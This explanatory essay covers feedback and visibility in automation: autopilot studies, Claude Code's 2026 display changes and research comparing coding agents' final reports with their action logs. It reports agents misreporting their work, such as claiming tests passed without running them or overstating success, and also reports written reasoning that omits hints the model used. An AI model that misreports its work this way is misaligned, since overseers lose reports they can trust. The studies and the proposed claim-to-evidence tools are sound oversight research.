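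That silence didn't alarm the first officer, because the captain rarely answered. The captain was also president of the airline, had recently hired the first officer, and often flew low. If he had acknowledged every call on earlier flights, the first missing reply would have been a warning. Routine feedback can be worth giving even when it contains nothing new, because people can notice when it stops.

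Norman uses this crash to show that poor feedback can cause an accident without automation. But the crash also weakens his comparison between the autopilot and the first officer, which relies on human colleagues talking and listening to each other, and they don't always do so. In a United Airlines simulator study that he cites, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the situation.

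### Would the crew listen?

Norman doesn't recommend adding an alarm for everything that might go wrong. He criticises alarms that sound when a single measurement passes a fixed limit. People have trouble using these alarms when there are many of them and they often sound for no good reason.

Even a fairly accurate alarm can be false most of the times it sounds if the fault is rare. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 flights develop a dangerous imbalance. An alarm sounds on all 10, but also on 2 per cent of the other 9,990 flights, perhaps because of turbulence. Crews will hear about 200 false alarms and 10 real ones, so only about 1 alarm in 21 is real. Setting the limit higher would reduce the false alarms, but crews would then learn of real faults later.

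A remark about a trend can be more useful than an alarm at a fixed limit. "I seem to be correcting this more and more" informs the captain early without declaring an emergency. But if the autopilot said something similar every time the wind changed, the crew would soon ignore it. Norman compares such systems to a nagging back-seat driver, and some users of coding agents have complained similarly about noisy displays.

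Long periods without problems may also make people less attentive. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman argues that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because the people supervising it become complacent. More frequent messages wouldn't necessarily help, since nearly all of them would report that everything was normal.

Staff in the Underground control room could adapt what they said to what their colleagues were doing. An assistant who saw that the controller was on the telephone could use a glance instead of speaking. Grinter describes how Space Shuttle mission controllers limited noise by dividing talk between several audio channels, each with its own topic. People could choose the channels relevant to their work, and by convention some of them only listened to certain channels.

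Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to build this kind of judgement into automatic equipment. A programmer could easily make an autopilot report increasing compensation, or a fuel system report a leak from the wrong tank, but the next fault might be one the programmer hadn't thought of. To deal with faults in general, a system would have to understand what its readings implied, then raise the matter without annoying people. He concluded that automation was at an awkward intermediate level, able to take over routine control but not to discuss it, and that engineers should make it either less intelligent or more so.

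An agent based on a language model can at least put an observation into words. The coding agent in the online shop could have asked whether to change the invoices too, but it didn't. So an agent that can write a helpful remark may still not recognise when one is needed. The scaffold would also have had to show the question where the developer would see it before accepting the change.

Norman's cases are a good argument against silent compensation, but they don't show that an autopilot that reported more to the crew would have prevented the accidents. When he wrote the paper, he was still planning a formal experiment to compare the autopilot with the first officer. A remark seems most likely to help when it reports a change, comes while there is still time to act, and is rare enough that people haven't learned to ignore it.

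### What people lose when others can see their work

Visibility takes attention from the person watching, and it can also put the person being watched at a disadvantage. Grinter describes a firm that set up a video link between its architects and its engineers. The architects wanted finished plans sooner than the engineers could check them, and the two groups regularly argued about this in meetings. The link revealed so much about how each group worked that it weakened both sides' ability to negotiate, and the firm didn't adopt it.

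In another organisation, staff had always written their monthly reports on their own computers. When they moved to a network, managers could look at the drafts. A half-finished report can make its author look careless, so staff became uneasy about which parts of the writing to do where managers could see them and which to keep private.

These offices differed from the Underground control room partly in how much choice people had over what others could observe. A controller could say one part of a radio call clearly and keep another part quiet, while the author of a draft on the network had much less control over who looked at it and when. The software developers in Grinter's own study had a system that people accepted more easily. It showed who was working on which files, but not the details of what they were doing. This was enough for them to coordinate their work, and they didn't find it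 invasive.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in *Making Work Visible* (1995) that any description of work is made by someone for some purpose, and that people who are far from a job tend to think it is simpler than it is. In one of her examples, lawyers at a firm thought that coding documents for a database was routine, but the staff who did it had to use judgement. If managers redesign or outsource a job based on a description that leaves out part of the work, the workers can suffer.

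Keeping work invisible also has risks. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss discuss nurses, whose work often goes unnoticed because other people treat it as part of the background. Whether a detailed list of what nurses do helps or harms them depends on who uses it and what for. It can help them get recognition and resources, but a hospital can also use it to monitor them more closely and reduce their discretion.

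A more orderly description can lose useful information. Heath and colleagues discuss British family doctors who kept using paper records years after getting computer systems with many of the same categories. The systems slightly changed how doctors entered a diagnosis, which made it harder to get an overall impression of a patient's illness or to notice what a colleague had hinted at in the notes.

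### When the worker is a machine

Most worries about surveillance depend on the observed worker having interests that exposure can damage. An engineer can lose bargaining power, for example, and a nurse can lose discretion. An autopilot has no working conditions to protect, so one important reason for keeping its intermediate steps private doesn't apply.

However, an agent's records can expose the people around it. An action log may show which files a developer asked the agent to open, how often they changed their mind, and how late at night they were working. If the agent reads a colleague's unfinished report, parts of the draft may end up in the log too. A manager who opens the log to check the agent could also use it to judge these people, who may not have expected anyone to read it. Limiting who can see the personal details would solve some of this problem without hiding the agent's actions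 from those who have to check them.

Suchman's point about descriptions applies to machines as much as to people. A trace shows only the steps a programmer chose to include, so a reader may think the task was simpler than it was, particularly if they have never done it. For the date change in the online shop, "1 file changed" would be accurate but would leave out the invoices.

The agent's log can also leave out human work. If the accounts department spots the wrong dates, phones the customers and sends new invoices by hand, none of this appears among the agent's tool calls. A manager who compares the log with the developer's old timesheets could conclude that the agent saved several hours, even though the accounts department spent longer than that correcting the mistake.

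## A coding agent that stopped showing file names

Early in 2026, users of Claude Code, a popular coding agent, argued with its maker, the AI company Anthropic, over a display not much more informative than "1 file changed". Claude Code usually runs in a terminal, a text-only window, and adds lines to it while it reads files, runs commands and makes changes.

Earlier versions displayed a line for each file the agent read. In an example from an article of 18 February 2026 by Tessl, a company that distributes add-ons for coding agents, the screen listed package.json, tsconfig.json and README.md, with the number of lines read in each. From version 2.1.20, the same work appeared as "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)". A search appeared as "Searched for 1 pattern", without the pattern.

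Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the official list of changes to Claude Code, dates version 2.1.20 to 27 January. The entry describes a change in the tense of the shortened lines, to present while the agent was working and past afterwards. It doesn't mention the missing file names, so even developers who read the release notes had no warning.

Anthropic had removed the file names from the default display, but the scaffold still had them and a user could see them by pressing a key. They were now at the edge of the user's horizon of observation.

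### What developers did with the names

In February, developers discussed the change at length on the forum Hacker News. A user called steinnes wrote that the file names had often shown what information the agent was missing. Steinnes could then interrupt and supply it before the agent filled its context window with the wrong material.

btown, a chief technology officer, explained that in a large codebase, files with "payment" in their names may belong to quite different parts of the business. At least once a day, the agent started looking in the wrong part, often because btown had written the request in a hurry. Btown wanted to watch the first few seconds of reading, check that the agent was in the right place, and then switch to another task.

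Suppose the developer at the online shop asks the agent to fix a rounding error in payments to suppliers, and the agent opens the code that charges customers' cards. If the screen shows the file name, the developer can stop the agent and point it to the right folder. If the screen shows only "Read 1 file", the developer may not notice the mistake until the agent proposes a change, and could even approve the change if it looks tidy.

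File names can also reveal a security problem. Many projects keep passwords in a file called .env, and "Read 1 file" doesn't show whether the agent opened that file or a harmless one. People can guard against this without watching the screen by setting rules on what the agent may read. The example settings in Anthropic's documentation forbid it to read .env files or a folder of secrets. Such rules cover only the files that someone thought to list.

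Other developers wanted the names so they could check a session afterwards. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, the page for an unofficial modification that restores them, explains that the shortened lines made a session's history harder to skim. The modification lists up to three names in brackets after the count. For more than three files, it shows the last name and the number of others. The display is still much shorter than the old one.

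Seeing the file names wouldn't have been enough to prevent the shop's mistake with the invoice dates. The agent opened only the file containing the date function, so the developer would have seen one reasonable name. Someone who knew that the invoices used the same function might have noticed that the agent hadn't opened any invoice code, but a missing name is harder to notice than a wrong one. The search result was much clearer evidence because it listed both uses.

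### Why Anthropic shortened the display

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the old display no longer suited the way the agent worked. He wrote that when Anthropic first released Claude Code, the model could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026, the latest model often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days. It made many more tool calls, and users often complained that the output was overwhelming.

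Cherny wanted the default display to help people find what mattered to them, such as file edits and particular tool calls. They could open the rest when they needed it. He also expected models to make fewer mistakes and run longer sessions, which would make a short display more useful.

The length of a session affects whether file names are worth reading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer needs half a second to read a file name, and 1 request in 20 sends the agent to the wrong part of the code, wasting ten minutes. If the developer catches half of these mistakes by reading the names, that saves an average of 15 seconds per request. In a session with 20 names, reading them takes 10 seconds, so it is worthwhile. With 200 names, it takes 100 seconds, so the developer should skip them.

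Btown's habit of reading only the first ten names avoids most of this reading time, because it takes 5 seconds however long the session lasts. An agent that has misunderstood the request will often open the wrong files near the start, but the developer would miss a wrong turn that came an hour later. Better models make wrong turns rarer, but an agent that runs for hours can waste much more time on each one.

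Several users asked Cherny what they were supposed to learn from "Read 2 files". He answered that Anthropic was trying to give people some understanding of what the model was doing without showing everything, and that it might hide more as models improved. Users can tell from a count whether the agent read anything before editing, but not whether it read the right files.

### A verbose mode that was no longer so verbose

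Cherny and his colleagues at Anthropic changed an existing option called verbose mode to show file names and leave out much of the other detail, rather than adding a separate setting for the names. Users could still see that detail by pressing Ctrl+O.

The option's name confused developers. The tip *verbose mode* (cboone, 2026), published on 10 January, recommends the old version because it displayed all of the model's thinking. Developers who remembered that version thought Cherny was telling them to put up with pages of text to get a few file names back. Cherny repeatedly explained that the option now did what they were asking for, and eventually agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed it.

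One user found that Ctrl+O gave more detail for only the last four messages, and that seeing the rest required a second shortcut, Ctrl+E. Cherny replied that many terminals are slow to draw large amounts of text, and that he would try raising the limit to 10 or 20 messages. Other developers disputed this explanation and blamed the way Anthropic had built the display.

The change was hardest on screen-reader users. One, who runs the technical side of an accessibility company, explained that the software reads the terminal aloud, line by line. A sighted developer can skip a block of text in verbose mode, but this user has to listen to all of it. The old lines with file names had given a usable amount of information. The new display seemed to give either too little or, in verbose mode, too much.

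Cherny suggested the new verbose mode again. The user asked whether it would read out only the file paths or other text too, since any extra text was a drawback. The argument that shorter displays save attention can therefore count against hiding file names, if users have to turn on a longer display to get them. A short line with the file names would have suited this user better than either of Anthropic's options.

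### Later changes to the display

On 17 February, Anthropic released version 2.1.45, which shows the current file or search pattern under the summary line while the agent is working. This restored some of what btown had wanted, but only if the developer was watching, because the name disappeared once the agent finished reading.

Users of Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, have seen something similar. In the forum thread *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, a user reports that the file name appeared beside "Reading" and then vanished, leaving only "Read". A reply suggested that an add-on making many tool calls might be affecting the display, so the change may have been a fault rather than deliberate. Either way, a developer who looked up a few seconds late would have missed the name.

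Anthropic later developed an even shorter display called focus mode, which shows the user only the agent's final message. From 10 April, the model wrote more self-contained summaries in this mode to allow for what the user couldn't see. The Underground controllers made a similar adjustment when they spoke part of a radio call clearly for a colleague. Researchers have studied how much these final messages leave out by comparing them with action logs.

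By mid-April, Ctrl+O switched between the normal and verbose transcripts, and focus mode had its own command. An unofficial copy of the settings reference, brewpirate's *UI & Display*, lists default, verbose and focus as the views a session can start in. According to Anthropic's documentation, from version 2.1.181 a user could turn on verbose mode with one short command instead of searching a settings screen.

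Anthropic also began displaying the whole of each command. Before 17 April, if a command of several lines began with a comment, which the computer ignores, the transcript might not display the lines after it. An agent could have run a command that began with "# run the tests" and deleted a folder on the next line. Anthropic described the old behaviour as a way to spoof the interface.

In release notes of 30 October, Anthropic (2026) announced a further precaution for users reviewing recently blocked actions. Claude Code does not let them approve an action they can't read in full, even if the terminal window is simply too short to show it. This fits Cherny's view that some actions deserve more attention than others. Reading an ordinary file changes nothing, while a command can delete work or send data elsewhere.

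### Hiding the model's reasoning

Anthropic also stopped showing summaries of the model's reasoning by default in interactive sessions. It listed the change in a digest of new features from around the start of April 2026, but the change had probably reached users some weeks earlier. *Claude Code Configuration*, by dsebastien, dates it to version 2.1.69, which followed a release of 4 March.

Cherny wrote on Hacker News on 6 April that Anthropic had hidden the reasoning because most people don't look at it. He said the model still reasoned as before, but Anthropic no longer had to prepare a summary, so users got their results sooner. Users could restore the summaries by changing the showThinkingSummaries setting.

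Cherny was replying to a user who had analysed stored transcripts and concluded that the model was reasoning much less than before. He pointed out that when Claude Code hides the reasoning, the transcripts on the user's computer don't contain it either, so someone analysing them could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He described the change as affecting only the interface, but it also affected what users could check later.

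The user was right that Anthropic had changed how the model reasoned. Cherny confirmed that since 9 February the model had set the length of its own reasoning. In early March, Anthropic also lowered the default level of effort, which it announced in a dialogue box, and it displayed the level the first few times people opened the program. Even so, richardjennings didn't know about the lower default until the quality of the work fell, and spent perhaps a day fixing the results.

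There was another problem that users couldn't have found by reading the model's latest reasoning. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) summarizes Anthropic's explanation of two months of complaints. On 26 March, Anthropic changed the scaffold to clear old reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour. It should have done this once, when the user came back, but a bug caused it to do so at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent became forgetful and repetitive because its earlier reasoning was no longer in its context window.

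Some developers were still uneasy in May. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from workshops in London. Attendees said they felt pushed out of programming as they watched the agent produce code for hours or days, and noted that it no longer displayed its reasoning. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, told Bloomberg that the system was "incredibly secure". Security was only part of their concern, though, and an agent that stays within its permissions can still misunderstand the task.

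### What displayed reasoning can and can't reveal

A model's written reasoning can influence the result without fully explaining it. Research from 2025 and 2026 has found that models often leave out things that affected their answers.

A Hacker News user replied to Cherny by quoting an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to questions. When the models used a hint, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

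So if a coding agent's reasoning doesn't mention something, that is only weak evidence that it didn't influence the agent. If the agent copies a wrong date format from an old comment in the code, it may describe the format in its reasoning as a sensible choice and never mention the comment. A developer would be more likely to find the cause from the list of files the agent had read.

The text can also mislead in the other direction. andersa had often seen the model write confused reasoning and then do the right thing, so a developer who interrupted whenever the reasoning looked wrong would sometimes stop an agent that was about to succeed.

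A person or program that summarizes the reasoning has to choose which parts to keep, and may drop the one sentence expressing doubt that the developer needed. When one user asked to see the full reasoning, others replied that Anthropic wouldn't allow it. They suspected that the company wanted to stop competitors from training models on it. Cherny had said only that few people looked at the reasoning and that hiding it saved time.

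A model's reasoning can be useful to read even when it is incomplete. While reading it, AquinasCoder often noticed that the original request had left out an instruction. A developer can learn this without knowing exactly how the model works. If the model writes in its reasoning that the tests probably don't matter, the developer can reply that they do.

Developers also benefit from comparing the agent's reasoning with its actions. trb had often seen the model write that it needed to look at several things to understand a problem, then carry on without looking at them. To catch this, the developer has to see both the stated plan and the file names, just as the navigation team needed more than two lines to find a bad bearing.

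A program can do some of this reading. gck1 runs agents unattended and uses a program to search their reasoning for warning signs. If the model describes a fix as "pragmatic", which in gck1's experience means a poor one, the program interrupts it with an instruction to make the correct fix. Once set up, the program needs none of the developer's attention, but it works only when the reasoning is available, and it finds only the warning signs the developer already knows to look for.

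### What Claude Code displays

The table lists what users see by default and where they can find more. Anthropic changes Claude Code several times a week, so each row includes the dates of its sources.

| Item | By default | On request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read and searches | A count, and the current file or pattern while the agent is working | File names in verbose mode | Anthropic, 17 February 2026; Cherny, February 2026 |
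| Commands | The command, with shortened output | Full output in verbose mode | Anthropic, 17 April 2026; dsebastien, undated |
| Reasoning | A progress hint without the reasoning itself | Summaries, after changing a setting | Anthropic, 15 April 2026; Cherny, 6 April 2026 |
| Context summaries | In the VS Code editor, a folded card | The summary, by opening the card | Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Memory notes | The agent saves notes automatically | The notes, through the /memory command or their folder | Anthropic, 26 February 2026; Anthropic, June 2026 |
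| Subagent transcripts | The subagent's final message | The subagent's session, through the /tasks command | Anthropic, 14 January 2026; Anthropic, 6 November 2026 |

The row on subagents shows that availability can improve without any change to the default display. Since 6 November, /tasks has listed subagents that finished earlier in a session, and a user can reopen one and send it a message, even after restarting Claude Code. Before then, a subagent could disappear from the list when it finished, which made it harder for a developer who became suspicious an hour later to find out what it had done.

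Session files are also available on request only for a limited time. According to Anthropic's documentation in June 2026, Claude Code keeps them for 30 days by default, then deletes them the next time it starts. If a customer of the online shop complains about an invoice six weeks after the date change, the transcript containing the search result may no longer exist. A company can choose a longer period or stop saving transcripts altogether.

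Companies that need a fuller record can use a setting, introduced on 16 April, that sends the complete requests and responses between Claude Code and the model to their own logging system. Anthropic describes it as a debugging tool. The log could help an investigator, but a developer is unlikely to have it open while working.

Claude Code shows a one-line recap of the session to a developer who has been away. This could help someone who returns after an hour and doesn't know what an accurate message refers to. But one line can't include much, and a model that has misunderstood the task may repeat the misunderstanding in the recap.

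### The evidence on each side

Anthropic's main evidence was that its own staff had used the shorter display for more than a month before release. Cherny reported that most users preferred it, but didn't say how many users there were, what Anthropic had asked them or how large the majority was. Staff who work on Claude Code also know what the shortened lines stand for and which key opens them, so they may have missed the file names less than other developers.

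He also gave no figures for his claim that most people don't look at the reasoning. The claim may well be true, but in January the reasoning was already behind Ctrl+O, and few people look at anything they have to open first. Usage is also a poor measure of value, because a developer might read the reasoning only once a week, on the day the agent goes badly wrong.

The users gave detailed examples from their own work of how file names can help. Most were about saving time by stopping the agent early, and few described a mistake that reached a finished product because the names were missing. People who were content with the new display had little reason to join the discussion. *Show File in Collapsed Read* records 184 reactions to a complaint on GitHub, where Anthropic handles problem reports, but that count doesn't show what percentage of Claude Code's users shared the complaint.

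Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.6, on 5 February, so comparing sessions before and after 27 January wouldn't isolate the effect of the new display. If users interrupted the agent less often that month, they might have been seeing less of its work, or it might have been making fewer mistakes. Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning users of the same model to the old or new display, then measuring how often they stopped the agent early and how much of its work they later had to undo. Related experiments with a web agent have tested whether fuller traces help people find errors in finished work.

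## Agents' final reports compared with their action logs

A developer who comes back to a finished task may read only the agent's final message, as in Claude Code's focus mode. The developer is then relying on the agent's own account of its work, much as the plotter on a ship relied on the bearing taker. The developer can also compare that account with the action log, whereas the bearing taker's sight kept no record for the plotter to check.

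*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a preprint by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich dated 14 September 2026, compares agents' final reports with their action logs across thousands of sessions. It also looks at what the agents had planned to do, an idea taken from Lucy Suchman. She argued in 1987 that people use plans to help them act but don't simply carry them out, and that work often looks more planned when somebody describes it afterwards. An agent that writes a plan, acts and then writes a report leaves enough text to measure how the three differ.

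### Plan, log and report

The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' real work with coding agents. The developers had opted into Entire, a tool that records sessions run from a terminal and stores them with the project's code. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, warn that these volunteers are early adopters and may not resemble other users. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a version with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, in which 82.9 per cent of the sessions were with Claude Code. The collection has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions.

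The agent's last message in each session served as its self-report. The plan came from the task lists that some agents keep and from remarks before the last tool call, such as "I'll read the config". A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the planned steps from these remarks and the separate claims from the reports.

To compare prose with tool calls, the researchers sorted every planned step, logged action and claim into six types: reading (opening or searching files), writing (creating or editing them), executing (running commands, tests or builds), network (fetching something from elsewhere), orchestrating (updating a task list or using a subagent) and other. These types leave out a lot of detail. For example, opening the invoice code and opening a list of holiday dates both count as reading.

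### How the measures work

Suppose the developer at the online shop asks the agent to raise the delivery charge. The agent plans to read the price settings, change the charge and run the tests. It then reads two files and edits two files, but runs no tests. In its final message, it reports that it read the settings, changed the charge and ran the tests. As action types, the three records are:

- Plan (P): read, write, execute
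- Log (L): read, read, write, write
- Report (R): read, write, execute

Two of the measures use the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, even if other steps come in between. The LCS of the plan and the log is "read, write", which has two steps.

Divergence is how far the agent departed from its plan:

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

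Here |P| is the number of steps in the plan, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. It would be 0 if the log contained every planned step in the planned order, and 1 if it contained none of them.

Omission is the share of logged actions that the report leaves out:

Omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to) / |L|

For this measure, the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. If a claim named a file or command, a program searched the log for it, and a language model decided most of the remaining cases. In the example, the claims about reading and changing the settings each match one action, and the claim about the tests matches none. The report therefore refers to two of the four actions, so omission is 1/2.

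Repair shows whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

The report contains the whole plan, so the first part is 3/3. It shares only "read, write" with the log, so the second part is 2/3. Repair is therefore 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive result means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did, and a negative result would mean the opposite.

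The fourth measure, recoverability, is how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the report alone. A language model read each report and listed the types of action it implied. The list's score is its F1, which combines the share of the list that is right with the share of the log that it covers. A perfect list scores 1. In the example, the model would list one read, one write and one execute. Two of these three are right, and they cover two of the four logged actions, which gives an F1 of 4/7, or about 0.57.

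### One action in eleven

The table gives the main results. A 95 per cent interval is a range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Measure | Sessions | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average omission | 5,115 | 0.906 | 0.903 to 0.910 |
| Average recoverability | 5,289 | 0.202 | Not given |
| Average divergence | 2,646 | 0.357 | Not given |
| Extra omission where developers later corrected the code | 4,796 | 0.016 | 0.006 to 0.025 |
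| Increase in repair as divergence goes from 0 to 1 | 2,327 | 0.771 | 0.648 to 0.895 |

On average, a report mentioned about one in eleven actions, and the model that read only the report recovered about a fifth of the log.

According to the preprint's abstract, neither figure depended on whether the session later needed human correction. The detailed results support this only in part. Reports left out slightly more when developers later changed or removed the agent's code, but the difference is about one action in a session of 59. The preprint reports practically no connection between recoverability and divergence, but doesn't compare recoverability with later correction.

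A developer therefore can't tell much about the quality of the work from how complete the report is. Divergence from the plan wasn't a warning sign either, since developers were just as likely to correct the code after a session with high divergence as after one with low divergence (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.74 to 1.35, where 1 means no difference).

### Which omissions matter

A good summary should leave out most of the log. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Because each claim could match only one action, the measure would count at least 55 of the 59 actions (93 per cent) as omitted, however well the agent wrote the report. If an agent reports that it changed the date format in all twelve export files, the developer learns about twelve edits, but the measure counts only one.

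A report's brevity also limits recoverability. If the model lists four actions from such a report and all four are right, the F1 is only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or about 0.13. The median in the study was 0.14. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report has to be shorter than a log, and are interested in how much shorter it is and what it leaves out. Their figures are a better measure of how much shorter the reports are than of what is missing from them.

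No person took part in the recoverability test. The researchers told the model not to list actions just because a competent agent would probably have taken them, but human readers may well infer actions this way. A developer who reads that the charge has changed will assume, almost certainly correctly, that the agent opened the settings file, but may also wrongly assume that it ran the tests. People might therefore recover more of the log than the model did, but also believe the agent took actions it never took.

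For the date change at the online shop, the agent made four tool calls (a search, opening the file, the edit and the test run). Its report mentioned only the edit and the tests, so its omission score was 1/2, far below the average. But one of the two omitted actions was the search, which showed that the invoices used the same date function. Another report could omit 56 of 59 actions without harm if those 56 only opened files that turned out to be irrelevant.

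In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) measured more directly how much of a log a reader needs. Two of them went through the logs of 96 tasks in which agents looked things up or used websites, and marked each step that someone would need to trace or verify the answer. They marked 297 of 1,177 steps, or 25 per cent. The others were mostly scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Coding may be different, but a similar count for SWE-chat would make its omission figures much easier to interpret, because it would show which reports leave out evidence and which leave out only steps like scrolling.

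### Do reports drift back towards the plan?

Reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the logs did. The median repair score was exactly zero, and the score was positive in 38.7 per cent of the sessions that had all three records. But where divergence was higher by a third, repair was higher by about 0.26 on average. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when an agent abandons its plan, its report is closer to the plan than its actions were.

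Part of this pattern follows from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any steps that the report shares with the plan are also in the log. Repair can therefore be above zero only when the agent departs from the plan, whatever its report says. The researchers checked that differences in record length didn't explain the result, but this check doesn't remove the built-in link. They could estimate the size of that link by pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session. If repair still rose nearly as much with divergence, the content of the agents' own reports would explain little of the pattern.

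A report can also lean towards the plan without containing anything false. Suppose the agent plans to read, write and execute as before, but this time it edits the settings, reads another file and then runs the tests. It reports that it read the files, changed the charge and ran the tests. Divergence and repair are both 1/3, as in the first example, but now every claim is true. The agent has only described its work in a more sensible order, as people often do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that the result doesn't show that agents intend to mislead or that their reports are wrong about outcomes.

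The plans are uncertain too. The researchers checked 171 extracted steps by hand and found that 33 weren't in the agent's text. They also had to leave out more than half the sessions because the agent had stated no plan they could recover.

### Were the claims true?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had also planned to measure how many claims the log failed to support. To test the language model that judged this, they coded 99 claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model and the researchers agreed on only 55. Their agreement was 0.185 (interval 0.109 to 0.262) on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model was also more lenient, accepting 37 claims that the researchers rejected and rejecting only 7 that they accepted.

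The model classified 35.3 per cent of all claims as unsupported, but the researchers drew no conclusion from that number after this test. The 63 claims they rejected by hand don't provide an overall rate either, because they chose the 99 claims in the test to cover the model's different verdicts, not to represent all reports. The same model also helped match claims to actions for the omission measure. The researchers argue that a lenient model can only make reports look more complete than they are, but the seven claims it wrongly rejected would have made reports look less complete.

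One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only commands that searched the text of the test files. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log ended with a command that only checked their status.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, later returned to SWE-chat and had people make this judgement. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work, and another verified the results. They found at least one claim that was false or went further than the records justified in 162 of the reports, or 37 per cent. An unsupported claim may still be true, and the researchers say the figure applies to their sample rather than to SWE-chat as a whole.

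They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69 per cent of these, the agent had overstated its success. Much of the work behind the claims was real. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the project's online repository and reported "Done". But the user had asked it to update a pull request (a proposal to add changes to a project), which drew on a different copy of the code. Another agent sent a fix for a website and reported that the site was "deployed and healthy". It had run a health check, but on the previous version.

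In these two cases, a quick look at the log might have made the developer more confident, because it would have shown passing tests and a successful check. The developer also had to ask which version the check applied to and where the changes had gone. Seifert and Hutchins called this condition perspective, and access to the log doesn't supply it.

### How users found out

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at a wider range of problems in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. About a quarter of the sessions came from SWE-chat. The rest came from histories that developers had exported with another tool, SpecStory, mostly from agents used inside a code editor. The researchers used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed those that the conversation didn't support,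 leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 per cent to be genuine.

In 22.6 per cent of the episodes, the agent misreported the state of its own work, for example by saying something was finished when it wasn't. The only more common problems were breaking an explicit instruction (38.3 per cent) and misunderstanding what the developer wanted (27.0 per cent). An episode could involve more than one problem.

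One developer asked an agent to recheck, item by item, that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column to store it in. In other cases, an agent said something on the screen worked, and the developer replied that it still failed. In Tang and colleagues' examples, users mostly discovered the misreports by trying the software, though the paper doesn't count how often this happened.

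Sometimes the user could catch an error from the report alone. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that created four to-do files and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. The user asked how that could be, and the agent recounted and found 10. The user could catch the mistake because the report gave both numbers and the user had some idea of what to expect. It would have been harder to notice if the agent had written only that it had updated the list.

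Agents rarely appeared to correct themselves. Only 1,504 of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' study had a visible resolution. In 91.5 per cent of these, the agent fixed the problem after the user objected. It corrected itself in 3.0 per cent, and the developer took over in the rest. But the study counted a problem only if a user raised it, so it would usually exclude mistakes that agents fixed before anyone complained, and false reports that users believed. The 22.6 per cent is therefore a share of the problems that users raised, and doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work.

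The same caution applies to the change over time. Between February 2025 and April 2026, misreporting made up a growing share of all episodes, while episodes overall became less frequent. When Tang and colleagues looked at editor and terminal sessions separately, the increase in share was not statistically significant in either. Misreporting was more common among terminal episodes, and there were more terminal sessions in the later months, which may explain part of the rise in misreporting's overall share.

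In the cases that Yang and colleagues followed, sorting out a misreport took a median of about six minutes of recorded agent time and three more messages from the user. These figures don't include the time users spent reading and thinking, or any harm done before they noticed the misreport.

### Linking each claim to the action behind it

To help a developer tell which parts of a report to believe, the scaffold could link each claim to evidence in the action log. "I changed the date function" would link to the edit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that a claim about an outcome needs a different kind of link. "The export works" should link to the action that checked it, and if the log contains no such action, the display could mark the claim as unchecked. The agent that reported passing tests without running any could not have linked that claim to a test run.

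*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a program that helps reviewers check the final messages of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, against its session records. The program runs alongside the agent and copies the records. A language model then groups them into steps and connects them with labeled links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the final message, follow the links back to a test or a changed file, and open the original record.

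In one of Kim and colleagues' two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a code library for working with networks. The function finds a short route that passes through given points in order. After the tests passed, the agent checked how the library handles points that don't exist, added a safeguard and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned only one successful test run, but the program's links showed which run had checked which behaviour. Kim and colleagues haven't tested the program with users. They also warn that the model may draw the wrong links, so the original records stay available for comparison.

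Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, suggest treating every claim as a record with a status. In their example, an agent writes that a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, while the experiment's log shows a smaller gain or none. A reviewer could find this claim by searching for claims that the evidence contradicts or fails to support, without reading the whole session.

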